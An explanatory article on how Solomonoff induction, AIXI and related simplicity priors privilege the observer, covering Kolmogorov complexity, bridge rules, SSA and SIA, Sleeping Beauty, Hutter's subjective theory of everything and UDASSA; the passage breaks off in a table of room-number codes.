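# Observer privilege in Solomonoff induction and other formal versions of Occam's razor

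## Simplicity priors and beliefs about which observer one is

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, into a probability distribution. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. Given a string of data, the theory gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the string, with more weight for shorter programs. Philosophers and computer scientists use it as an idealised model of how a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn from experience.

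Observer privilege arises because the data in most applications of Solomonoff induction are a single observer's experiences, and the theory measures simplicity from that observer's standpoint. A reasoner using the theory can therefore treat its own point of view as a special place in the universe. It can also assign unequal probabilities to being one or the other of two observers with identical experiences. The problem involves two subjects that developed separately, the mathematics of simplicity and the philosophy of beliefs about who, where and when one is.

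### Measuring simplicity by the length of programs

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a fixed table of rules for what to do next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can simulate any other by reading a coded description of it from their tape, so they can run any program.

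Description complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, takes one universal machine U as its yardstick. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A loop that prints "9" a thousand times takes about thirty characters of ordinary code, or roughly 250 bits. A program that prints the random digits usually has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. The program has to produce one exact string, so a short description like "a random thousand-digit number", which fits an enormous number of strings, is not enough.

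Most strings, like the random digits, cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. No algorithm can compute K exactly, because a program shorter than the best one found so far may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print the string. A search can therefore lower the estimate of K, but there is no general way to tell when the estimate is final.

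The definition depends on the choice of U, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Take two universal machines, F1 and F2. Since F2 is universal, some program I interprets on F2 everything that anyone has written for F1. Put I in front of the shortest F1 program for x, and F2 will print x. So, writing K₁ and K₂ for complexity on the two machines,

K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + length(I)

The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for F2. Changing the machine therefore changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every string.

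An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters when the string has a complexity of a billion bits, but it can outweigh a twenty-bit difference between two hypotheses, and arguments about observers often depend on differences that small. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, because a designer can build the string into the machine. They reply that such a machine is unnatural, and propose to count a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine.

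### From program lengths to predictions

To serve as a basis for probabilities, programs have to be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can determine from the program itself where it ends, so no program is the beginning of another. If every string of bits were a program, there would be 2^n programs of length n, each with weight 2^-n. Each length would then contribute a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1.

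The universal prior gives a string x the combined weight of the programs that produce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that merely add superfluous bits to a shorter one. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* equivalently describes M(x) as the probability that the universal machine's output starts with x when its program is chosen by fair coin flips. A particular ten-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning up, and each further bit halves the chance. The shortest program that fits the data therefore makes the largest single contribution, 2^(−K(x)), but every program that fits keeps some weight.

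Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning this prior on the data so far. The probability of a next symbol is M(data followed by that symbol) divided by M(data), up to a small correction for programs that print the data and then produce nothing more. The reasoner discards every program whose output contradicts the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 100 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 110 bits that continues with a 0. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the reasoner assigns a probability of about 99.9 per cent to a 1.

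Real sources of data may involve chance, and a second construction allows for this directly. It mixes all computable probability distributions μ, giving each the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

Solomonoff's error bound states how much this reasoner can get wrong in total. Suppose that the data come from some computable distribution μ, unknown to the reasoner. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the reasoner gives to a 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square it. Average over the data that μ might generate, and add up the results over all future time. Solomonoff proved the following fourteen years after his first paper, according to Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*:

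Σ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ) + constant

The proof uses the fact that μ is part of the mixture M, so M gives every string at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. This limits the reasoner's accumulated shortfall against μ, measured in logarithms, to K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The expected squared error at each step is at most half the shortfall at that step. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error over infinitely many predictions is therefore at most about 347, plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the expected error at each step must shrink towards zero, so the reasoner's probabilities converge on the true ones.

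Other versions of the bound omit the factor of 1/2. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound is K(μ) ln 2 because they add the squared errors for every possible next symbol instead of for one. For deterministic sequences, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) quotes a bound on the error probabilities themselves, which sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant if the sequence has a self-delimiting description of k bits.

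These results concern the ideal predictor's forecasts of the data, and nobody can run that predictor. It is harder to say whether the results also correct a reasoner's view of its own place in the world. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors whose total logarithmic loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by η bits, averaged over data from the universal mixture. They found that the extra squared error on an individual source μ can be of the order of η · 2^K(μ). If η is 0.001 and the source's complexity K(μ) is 30 bits, this is about a million. When the sources are drawn from the prior, the extra error averages out to the order of η, so the large errors occur on complex sources with low prior probability.

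AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, extends the scheme from prediction to action. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, and its weight is again 2^(−length(q)). The agent drops every program that fails to reproduce its history so far. For each possible plan, it computes the total reward under each surviving program up to some horizon and averages these totals by weight. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that no loss bound comparable to those for prediction can hold for an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a known failure, the "dogmatic prior", which gives so much weight to programs where any departure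 from a certain policy brings zero reward forever that the agent may never converge to acting optimally.

### Self-locating belief

Philosophers use possible worlds to distinguish what the world is like from who in it is reasoning. A possible world is a complete way things could be. An ordinary belief, such as the belief that it rained in Oslo yesterday, narrows down which possible world is actual, but some beliefs are about which observer in that world one is.

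In a thought experiment, a woman goes to sleep knowing that a machine will make a perfect copy of her overnight. Two people with the same memories wake in rooms that look identical from the inside, one with a green outer door and the other with a red one. A book on each bedside table records every fact about the world, including the colours of the doors, the positions of both sleepers and the exact course of their thoughts. The woman reads all of it and still cannot tell whether her own door is green, because everything in the book is true whichever room she is in. If somebody then tells her that her door is green, she learns something even though she cannot rule out any possible world.

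A centred world is a possible world with one observer and one time marked as its centre. A self-locating belief is a belief about the centre. The book identifies the actual world but leaves two possible centres in it, and the news about the door rules out one of them. Because the centre includes a time, even a person with no copies can be uncertain about it, for instance after waking from a long sleep without a clock.

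Deriving probabilities for centred worlds from probabilities for possible worlds requires a further rule for how to divide a world's probability among its observers, and for whether a world should gain probability because it contains more of them. Two rules dominate the literature, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class of observers in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers you might have been, for the purpose of the argument. You multiply each world's prior probability by the fraction of its reference class that has your evidence.

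Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence, rather than by the fraction who do. A world with a thousand such observers gets a thousand times the boost of a world with one, even if everyone in both worlds has your evidence and the fractions are therefore equal.

### Sleeping Beauty

The difference appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Bostrom describes in his chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. On Sunday Beauty learns the rules of an experiment and goes to sleep. She wakes on Monday without knowing the day, hears in the afternoon that it is Monday, and goes back to sleep in the evening. The experimenters then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they do not wake her on Tuesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again. The question is what probability she should give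 to heads just after waking.

In this problem we count observer-moments, each of which is Beauty at a particular awakening. The heads world contains one awakening and the tails world two, and all three feel the same. If the reference class contains only these awakenings, then under SSA every awakening in each world has Beauty's evidence, so heads keeps its prior probability of 1/2, and the 1/2 for tails is split equally between the two days. SIA gives the tails world twice the weight because it has twice as many awakenings, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

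| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she hears it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000. If the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads, and it seems odd for Beauty's probability of heads to differ from that frequency. David Lewis defended 1/2 in 2001 on the grounds that the coin is fair, Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, and she appears to learn nothing new by waking.

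The last column of the table shows a problem for the answer 1/2. On Monday afternoon the coin has not yet been tossed, but under SSA with this reference class, Beauty's credence that it will land heads is 2/3, even though she knows the coin is fair. A defender of 1/2 has to accept this or change the reference class.

Changing the reference class changes the answer. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* works through the case in which Beauty also counts the periods when she is awake and knows what day it is. Her evidence of having just woken up then belongs to one of three observer-moments if the coin lands heads and two of four if it lands tails, which gives heads a probability of 2/5. If she also includes many outsiders unconnected to the experiment, the probability approaches 1/3. Bostrom concludes that the problem as usually posed is underdetermined. SSA gives 1/2 only with a narrow reference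 class, while SIA gives 1/3 without needing a reference class.

### Where the two subjects meet

SSA and SIA both start with a prior over worlds, which can come from any source, and then apply a rule about the observers in those worlds. Solomonoff induction has no separate step for observers, because its hypotheses are programs that print a particular observer's data.

Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* shows how naturally this comes about. One character asks for the prior probability that Canada will invade the United States. The other, who defends the theory, tells her that she must first turn the question into a sequence to predict. He suggests all the sensory data she has ever received, down to the raw nerve signals from her retina. Her question about two countries then becomes a question about how her own sensory data will continue.

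A program that prints such a record may well do so by computing a whole universe, but it must also pick out one observer's data from everything else in that universe. The instructions for doing this, called the bridge rule, add to the program's length. If the universe holds two people with the same experiences so far, the programs that read off the first person's data differ from those that read off the second's, and may have different lengths. Their weights under the universal prior amount to probabilities of being one person or the other. Someone who adopts the prior to forecast the weather therefore also assigns probabilities to which observer she is. These probabilities come from the lengths of programs, without any count of observers or choice of reference class.

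## How a simplicity prior over observations privileges the observer

Penalising hypotheses for the length of their bridge rules creates two problems, and a theory can have either one without the other. Cartesian privilege is a problem about what the world is like, because it leads the reasoner to take seriously theories in which the laws of nature change with what the reasoner sees. Unequal observer weights are a problem about self-locating belief, because the prior favours being the observer with the shorter bridge rule.

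### Simple laws and simple observations

The name "Cartesian privilege" comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she points out that when physicists call a theory simple or elegant, they mean the equations for its basic ingredients, such as particles, fields or strings, not the enormously complicated equations that would predict the colour at each point on somebody's retina. AIXI, however, measures the complexity of the whole map from the agent's actions to its observations. The laws of physics alone are not such a map, so they are not a hypothesis until someone adds a bridge rule.

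"Cartesian" refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. A Cartesian framework divides the universe cleanly into an agent and an environment, which affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), explain what a bridge rule has to do for an agent that controls a robot. It specifies where in the universe the robot is. It translates the quantities of the physical theory, such as a quantum wavefunction, into the values of the pixels in the robot's camera. In the other direction, it translates the agent's commands to the robot's arms into changes in the physical state. A program built on these lines has a length of roughly

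laws + initial state of the universe + bridge rule

Kosoy and Appel think that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws, though far fewer than the state of the universe. They do not calculate this, but their judgement is understandable because the equations of a fundamental theory are short, while a rule that finds one camera among all the matter in the universe and converts wavefunctions into pixels must handle a lot of detail.

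The division into three parts is also an assumption. The shortest program for an observer's data might use the same bits for two purposes, for instance by using part of the laws as a coordinate for finding the observer. When the parts overlap, the length of the bridge is best understood as the number of bits the program needs beyond the shortest program for the world alone.

The length of the bridge rule weakens the usual case for a simplicity prior. People trust Occam's razor because the world seems to follow simple laws, but a hypothesis that includes a long bridge rule is not simple, even if its laws are. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy takes this as a sign that something may be wrong, then looks for specific cases where the agent reasons badly. One reply is that an agent with plenty of data will soon learn a thousand-bit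 bridge rule.

### Trading laws against bridge rules

Bridge rules affect an agent's comparison of two theories only if the rules differ in length. An example from Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) shows why they may differ. Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or grey, and that the four patches show the states of the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

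Cai considers two explanations of what it has seen. Hypothesis A has complicated physics but a simple bridge rule, under which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. In its physics, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B's only physical rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. To fit the same data, it adds an exception to the bridge rule, so that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would.

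Both hypotheses fit all of Cai's data, but they differ about the laws, about a tile that Cai cannot see and about which colours will come next. A reasoner who looks only at total length will prefer the shorter hypothesis, whether it is shorter because of its physics or because of its bridge.

Bensinger warns that if bridge rules can be arbitrarily complex, the universe might consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. But if the rules must be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own experiences. The universal prior penalises the apricot hypothesis because its bridge rule would have to contain most of the data. However, the prior penalises a bit of bridge rule as much as a bit of physical law, and Bensinger's example gives no reason to think that the penalties should be equal.

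An agent's designers could try to avoid the problem by giving it one fixed bridge rule. Bensinger objects that they would have to be certain how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and that the rule could become false if the agent's hardware changed. He wants agents to treat bridge rules as hypotheses and revise their probabilities in light of evidence. Kosoy and Appel instead try to do without bridge rules by having the agent search a described world for its own program.

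*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the difficulty to AIXI's picture of the environment, which has a slot for the agent. The paper compares AIXI to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and does not appear in it. Real agents are inside the environment they reason about and are made of the same material as the rest of it.

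Bensinger proposes an agent that separately represents what it knows about itself, what the universe is like and how the two connect. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure, and say it is not how they imagine babies learning. They also note that each hypothesis would describe the universe as if from outside, which Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere. Describing it that way is perhaps strange for an agent inside the universe. Their doubt applies to any fix for Cartesian privilege that starts by describing the world from no one's standpoint.

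### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera for the first time, and every pixel goes black. The agent has a good theory of ordinary physics. It also has to consider a rival theory in which ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then a change occurs in the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. A physicist would dismiss the rival theory at once, because nothing in physics singles out this camera.

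For AIXI, the rival is only slightly more complex than the ordinary theory. Its program already outputs the pixel values, so checking whether they are all zero adds little code. When Kosoy gives this example in the interview, Filan adds that the constant might change to a simpler number, so that the new value would also take little code to specify. A theory that describes the world from no one's standpoint has no list of pixels to check, so stating the same exception would require locating this camera in the universe and defining what it means for its pixels to be black.

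The following bit counts are invented for illustration. They compare how much each way of stating the exception adds to the ordinary theory.

| How the theory states the exception | Finding the camera and reading its pixels | Checking that all are black | Changing the constant | Total added | Weight relative to ordinary physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In terms of the agent's observations | 0 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits | 30 bits | about 1 in 10^9 |
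| In terms of physics | 1,000 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits | 1,030 bits | about 1 in 10^310 |

The agent's past data cannot change the ratio in the last column, because the two programs produce the same output until the pixels first go black. The agent could cover the camera to test them, but that would settle only this one case. Many other visually simple events will not have happened yet, such as a picture in which every pixel is the same shade of red, and each allows its own exceptions that take few bits to specify.

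Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about the consequences of events that are simple to describe in terms of observations, but the example supports a weaker conclusion. A change in the fine-structure constant is only one of the things that might happen when the pixels go black. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all self-delimiting descriptions of what happens next sum to at most 1. With a 20-bit check, these exceptions together weigh at most about a millionth as much as ordinary physics. On a universal machine where the check takes three bits, the limit is an eighth. How uncertain the agent is about the consequences of the towel therefore depends on the length of the check, which is small and varies with the machine. The difference between the two rows of the table is more robust, because it depends on the number of bits needed to find the camera,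 and an exception stated in terms of observations doesn't need those bits.

### Robots, dust and quarks

Before it has any data, an agent with this kind of prior has to spread its probability over being anything whose states a bridge rule could read. Kosoy and Appel argue that the agent would find being a random clump of dust in outer space about as plausible as being a robot. The prior doesn't favour matter that can perceive or think, and a rule that turns the dust's motions into a stream of observations is about as hard to specify as one that does the same for the robot's computer.

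Most of the rules for dust would produce the wrong pictures, so data from a working camera would count heavily against them. Kosoy and Appel object to the agent needing data to discount these rules at all. A scientist choosing between theories of physics does not begin by giving serious weight to the possibility that she is interstellar dust. Because the agent has to eliminate so many such rules, Kosoy and Appel suspect that it is not using Occam's razor properly.

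The same reasoning raises the question of why one is not a quark. A program that simulates physics already contains the terms needed to describe a quark, so a rule for reading off the history of a single quark might be short. A rule for reading off what a person sees has to track a changing collection of atoms, and may also need some definition of seeing. If shorter bridge rules are more probable, a reasoner should expect its data to be the history of a particle rather than the experiences of a person.

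A defender of the prior can answer that, since we are observers, the rules for observers must be shorter than they look. This may be true, but it revises the estimate of the rules' length after the original estimate led to a bad prediction. A better defence is that other theories do not explain why we are observers either. SSA and SIA both assume that one is an observer and concern only which observer one is. The question arises more directly for the universal prior because it assigns probabilities to every possible string of data, including strings that no observer would ever have.

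### Theories of origins

People often favour a theory partly because it explains why they exist. Natural selection explains how humans came to exist, and those who accept it can use it to predict other things. Kosoy and Appel give the example of predicting that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent cannot reason from its own existence in this way, because it takes its existence as given.

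A Bayesian reasoner raises the probability of a theory when that theory made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Suppose one theory of biology gave a one in two chance that anyone like you would ever exist, and a rival theory gave a one in a million chance. If your existence counts as evidence, it favours the first theory by a factor of 500,000. Both SSA and SIA allow for this update, since they give no weight to worlds in which nobody has your evidence. But every hypothesis in AIXI presupposes that the agent is there to receive observations, so the agent's existence favours none of them.

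In the interview with Filan, Kosoy makes the stronger claim that in a Cartesian framework, questions about what happened before the agent existed, or what led to its existence, make no sense, so the agent cannot reason about evolution or cosmology in these terms. This seems to go too far, because a program can compute billions of years of a universe's history before it returns the agent's first observation. If that history helps to predict the fossils the agent later digs up, the program will gain weight over programs without it. So the agent can find evidence for evolution in fossils and resistant bacteria, but it cannot use its own existence as further evidence.

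### Two people with the same experiences

The discussion so far has assumed one agent with one stream of observations. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear which inputs and outputs are the agent's own. In Solomonoff induction, several bridge rules can then produce the same data from the same world.

Suppose that Anna and Ben live in one world and have had exactly the same experiences so far. Each of them asks how probable it is that she or he is Anna. A program that prints Anna's data consists of a program for the world and a bridge rule of, say, 200 bits. For Ben the program for the world is the same, but the bridge rule takes 203 bits. The cost of the world cancels, and if we count only the shortest bridge rule for each person,

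P(Anna) = 2^(−200) / (2^(−200) + 2^(−203)) = 8/9

Anna and Ben should each be about 89 per cent confident of being Anna, although nothing in their experience distinguishes them. Each additional bit in Ben's bridge rule would halve the odds of being Ben, and at a difference of twenty bits they would be about one in a million. Both programs have printed the same data so far, so the data cannot correct these odds. If Anna and Ben are about to see different things, the prior also leads each of them to expect what Anna will see.

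The three bits may not reflect anything important about Anna. She might just be in a room with a smaller number on its door, or beside a landmark that is easy to describe. The bits may not even reflect a fact about the world, since on another universal machine Ben's bridge rule might be shorter, and both of them should then expect to be Ben. Kosoy and Appel worry that someone running a simulation could exploit such differences by making the people inside it easier to locate than the people outside.

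### Why a cure for one problem may not cure the other

Cartesian privilege can arise in a world with a single observer, as the towel example shows, but unequal observer weights require at least two observers. Two simple modifications of the prior show that a theory can remove either problem without removing the other.

The first modification weights each possible world by the length of a description written from no one's standpoint. It then divides that weight among the world's observers, halving a person's share for each extra bit needed to specify her position. A fixed rule determines what each observer experiences, so the bridge cannot contain exceptions. Under this prior, a law that changes when one particular camera goes dark incurs the full 1,030-bit penalty from the earlier example, and the agent can ignore it. But Anna's position still takes three bits fewer to specify than Ben's,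 so each of them is 89 per cent confident of being Anna.

Alternatively, one could keep AIXI's way of scoring hypotheses and change only how it treats people with the same experiences. For each world, one would add up the weights of the programs that read off Anna's data and those that read off Ben's, and divide the total equally between them. The probability of being Anna would then be 1/2. But the theory on which physics changes when all the pixels go black would still take only 30 more bits to specify than ordinary physics, so this prior doesn't solve the towel problem.

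## First view: weigh observers by how simply they can be located

Marcus Hutter, whose agent AIXI served as the main example of Cartesian privilege, thinks a theory should include the bits for a bridge rule. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010), he argues that these bits belong in the theory because a description of the world predicts nothing without the observer's location. UDASSA, which Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Paul Christiano developed on mailing lists and blogs, applies the same idea to self-locating belief. Your chance of being a particular observer halves with each extra bit needed to locate that observer.

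### Theories that contain everything

Hutter's main example is a theory that includes so much that it is useless. It consists of the endless string 11011100101..., made by joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The decimal version is called Champernowne's number. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in the binary string, so if a finite string can record the whole history of the universe, that record appears too. A program of a few lines prints the string, so the theory is shorter than any theory in physics, and it leaves nothing out.

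But the string also contains every film that matches ours up to today and then continues differently, so to learn what happens tomorrow, a reasoner has to know where in the string she is. If we read the recording of our universe as a binary number u, it is the u-th item in the list, so stating its position takes as many bits as writing it out. The address therefore has to contain all the information that the short program seemed to save, and Hutter calls this a theory of nothing.

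Ordinary science has made milder versions of the same trade. A small child who thinks she is the centre of the world needs no coordinates for herself. Once she accepts that the Earth is the centre, she has to specify which person she is. With the Sun at the centre, she must also specify her planet, and in modern cosmology, her star. Hutter estimates that these additions take 111 bits in total. About 3 × 10^22 stars have ever formed, so if a program sorts them by date of creation, a 75-bit index picks out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion.

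For comparison, he guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. A person's address would add less than one per cent to that length.

Kosoy and Appel, by contrast, thought that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws. The estimates differ partly because Hutter's 111 bits cover only the index. A program that sorts stars needs a definition of a star, a program that numbers people needs a definition of a person, and the equations for particles contain neither. The program also has to turn the chosen person's brain activity into a stream of data. Hutter's formal definition counts the bits for all of this, but his estimate does not. The omission matters little when we compare two people in the same world, if the same definitions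 work for both.

Hutter also compares the geocentric and heliocentric models, using all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as data. The geocentric model describes the planets more or less as people see them from Earth, so its bridge rule is simple. The heliocentric model needs a longer rule, which converts positions around the Sun into positions in the sky. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric model is preferred only if its simpler account of the planets saves more bits than the conversion adds. Where a model gets a position wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections, which makes the geocentric model's total description much longer.

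A multiverse that runs every possible program has almost the same total description length as ordinary physics. Locating our universe in it requires specifying our universe's program, which a physicist would have written down anyway. The only addition is the instructions for running all the programs in turn, which take a fixed number of bits.

### Hutter's definition

Hutter formalises the idea with two programs. The first, q, makes the universal machine U print a universe u. The second, s, reads that universe and prints the observer's data o:

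U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

The program q contains the laws and the initial state, and s is the bridge rule, which covers where the observer is, which way it faces and what it can perceive. Hutter uses a video camera as his observer, to avoid disputes about human minds. A pair (q, s) qualifies if its output matches the observer's data so far without a single wrong bit. Among the qualifying pairs, he selects the one with the smallest total

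length(q) + length(s)

and predicts the future by letting that pair run on. For Champernowne's string, q is tiny but s has to contain the whole recording, so the pair loses to ordinary physics.

If a theory involves chance and gives the observed data a probability P, Hutter adds a further |log₂ P| bits, enough to record how the chance events turned out. The theory that a coin is fair is very short, but any particular run of 100 tosses adds 100 bits to its total. If the tosses matched the binary digits of π, a program that computes π would have the smaller total after enough tosses.

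This rule selects a single pair. If two people have the same data, it selects only the pair for the person with the shorter bridge rule. Assigning a probability to being each person requires summing over all the qualifying pairs, as in Solomonoff induction.

### Universal self-sampling

To explain why shorter programs should be more likely to be right, Hutter starts by assuming that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to L bits, where L then grows without limit. He calls this universal self-sampling. It has no built-in preference for short programs, and most programs of up to L bits are nearly L bits long.

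The preference comes from padding. If a program of l bits prints our universe, it still does so when somebody adds bits at the end that the machine never reads. There are about 2^(L−l) ways to fill the remaining space, so a program that is ten bits shorter has about 1,024 times as many padded versions. A theorem of algorithmic information theory ensures that the total number of programs for the same output is not much larger than this. Now let l be the length of the shortest program that fits the past, and l′ the length of the shortest program that fits the past followed by some particular future. The share of programs that lead to that future is then

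P(future | past) ≈ 2^(−(l′ − l))

As L grows, these probabilities approach those of Solomonoff induction.

Unlike SSA, this method needs no reference class. Hutter samples from all universes and all locations in them, "living or dead", and rules out the locations that do not fit the data.

To keep his proof short, Hutter assumes that the observer sees the whole universe, so s drops out of the calculation. The proof therefore supports a penalty on the length of q but not on the length of s. It extends to s if we also choose the bridge rule by drawing a program at random, as Hutter assumes elsewhere in the paper. Each observer then receives a share proportional to 2^(−length(s)). But drawing the rule this way gives equal chances to programs rather than to people, and someone who thinks that identical people deserve equal chances has no reason to accept it.

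### From Dai's mailing list to UDASSA

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started a mailing list in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (Dai, 1998), he asked, among other things, what prior probabilities a person should assign to which universe she is in. That June, *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998) compared several ways to assign probabilities to observer-moments, which Dai called observer-instants.

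One option was to give each observer-moment the full universal prior of the world that contains it. Dai rejected this because a world that counts upwards, like Champernowne's string, has a short program and contains an enormous number of observer-moments, so such worlds would receive nearly all the probability. Another was to divide each world's prior equally among its observer-moments, which works only if their number is finite. The option that became UDASSA encodes the observer-moment itself as a string of bits, without initially considering worlds, and gives it the universal prior of that string. Dai noted that this method depends less than equal division on what one counts as an observer.

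The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney, a cryptographer who was active on Dai's list, explains the idea in *Summary of UDASSA*. Suppose somebody scans your brain now and writes out the scan as a string in a standard format. The universal prior of the string is called the measure of your observer-moment. Your chance of being a given observer-moment is proportional to its measure.

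Finney noticed that this view seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3. The number 3 has a very short program, so its measure is high. He proposed that we consider only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction is sensible, but it brings back something like a reference class.

He also suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects the observer. Writing w for the world part and c for the part that locates the observer, the measure is then roughly

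Σ 2^(−(length(w) + length(c)))

summed over all the pairs that output the observer-moment. Since this is a sum, exact copies count. If a world contains two copies of you and each takes the same number of bits to find, the experience has twice the measure that it would have with one copy.

A rough calculation shows why a program that describes the universe and then locates an observer in it may be shorter than one that writes out the observer's data directly. The visible universe could fit about 3 × 10^83 regions the size of a brain, so an index of about 280 bits can pick out any of them. Another 60 bits or so fix the time to within a tenth of a second. The program must also include the laws of physics and a rule for turning a brain's state into data, but writing out a scan of the brain directly might take gigabytes.

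The same reasoning avoids the conclusion that minds are everywhere. Given a suitable translation, the vibrations of atoms in a crystal match any pattern of thought, but the translation has to contain the whole pattern, like the bridge rule for Bensinger's apricot universe.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches at every quantum event, so an observer's address has to include a branch. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, feared that this would make the address enormous and the measure of every observer practically zero. The most attractive solution he saw was that the many-worlds interpretation is false and a short program generates all apparently random events, but he was not happy with it.

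An easier answer seems to be that branches that differ only in some distant galaxy contain the same observer-moment, and UDASSA adds up their weights. The address then needs bits only for the chance events that left a trace in the observer's own data. A program that simply lists the data needs bits for those events too.

### Do programs really come in two parts?

Calculating who is easier to find requires two assumptions about the shortest programs for a person's data. The first is that these programs compute a world and then extract the person's data from it. The second is that the text of each program divides in the same way, with one stretch of bits for the world and another for the extraction. Both assumptions are needed for the world part to have the same length for everyone in that world, so that it cancels when we compare them.

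The assumption about how the program works is the more plausible of the two, since the best known compressions of our data describe an external world. But showing that a world plus an address is shorter than a list of the data isn't enough, because a program might compress the data in some way nobody has thought of. The assumption about the text is weaker. If part of the laws doubled as a coordinate, as in the earlier example, whoever lived at that coordinate would be unusually easy to find.

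Christiano, a computer scientist, arrived at UDASSA independently in 2011, according to the wiki page *UDASSA*. After Dai pointed out the resemblance, Christiano added a note to his post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* crediting Dai with exactly the same idea. His writing, which described a person by a universe and a place in it, did much to spread the two-part picture. He has since said he does not hold the assumption in that simple form. He applies the simplicity prior to a person's subjective state rather than to centred worlds. This leaves open whether the shortest program for an experience computes a world at all.

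### A million numbered rooms

Under both assumptions, we can calculate the unequal weights for a simple case. Suppose a million people with identical experiences are in identical rooms, whose doors are numbered 1 to 1,000,000 on the outside. Suppose also that the shortest way to find any of them is an instruction that is the same for everyone, followed by the room number.

The machine must be able to detect where the number ends. One standard code writes the number n in binary and puts a zero in front for each digit after the first. This code uses 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The code for room 1 is 1. The binary form of 10 is 1010, so the code for room 10 is 0001010, or seven bits. A million has twenty binary digits, so its code has 39 bits.

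A different prior gives different odds. If someone writes the program by rolling a three-sided die for each symbol, with 0, 1 and "stop" as the possible results, each additional digit divides the weight by three.

| Room | Length of code | Weight | Odds in favour of room 1 | Odds under the three-symbol prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | – | – |
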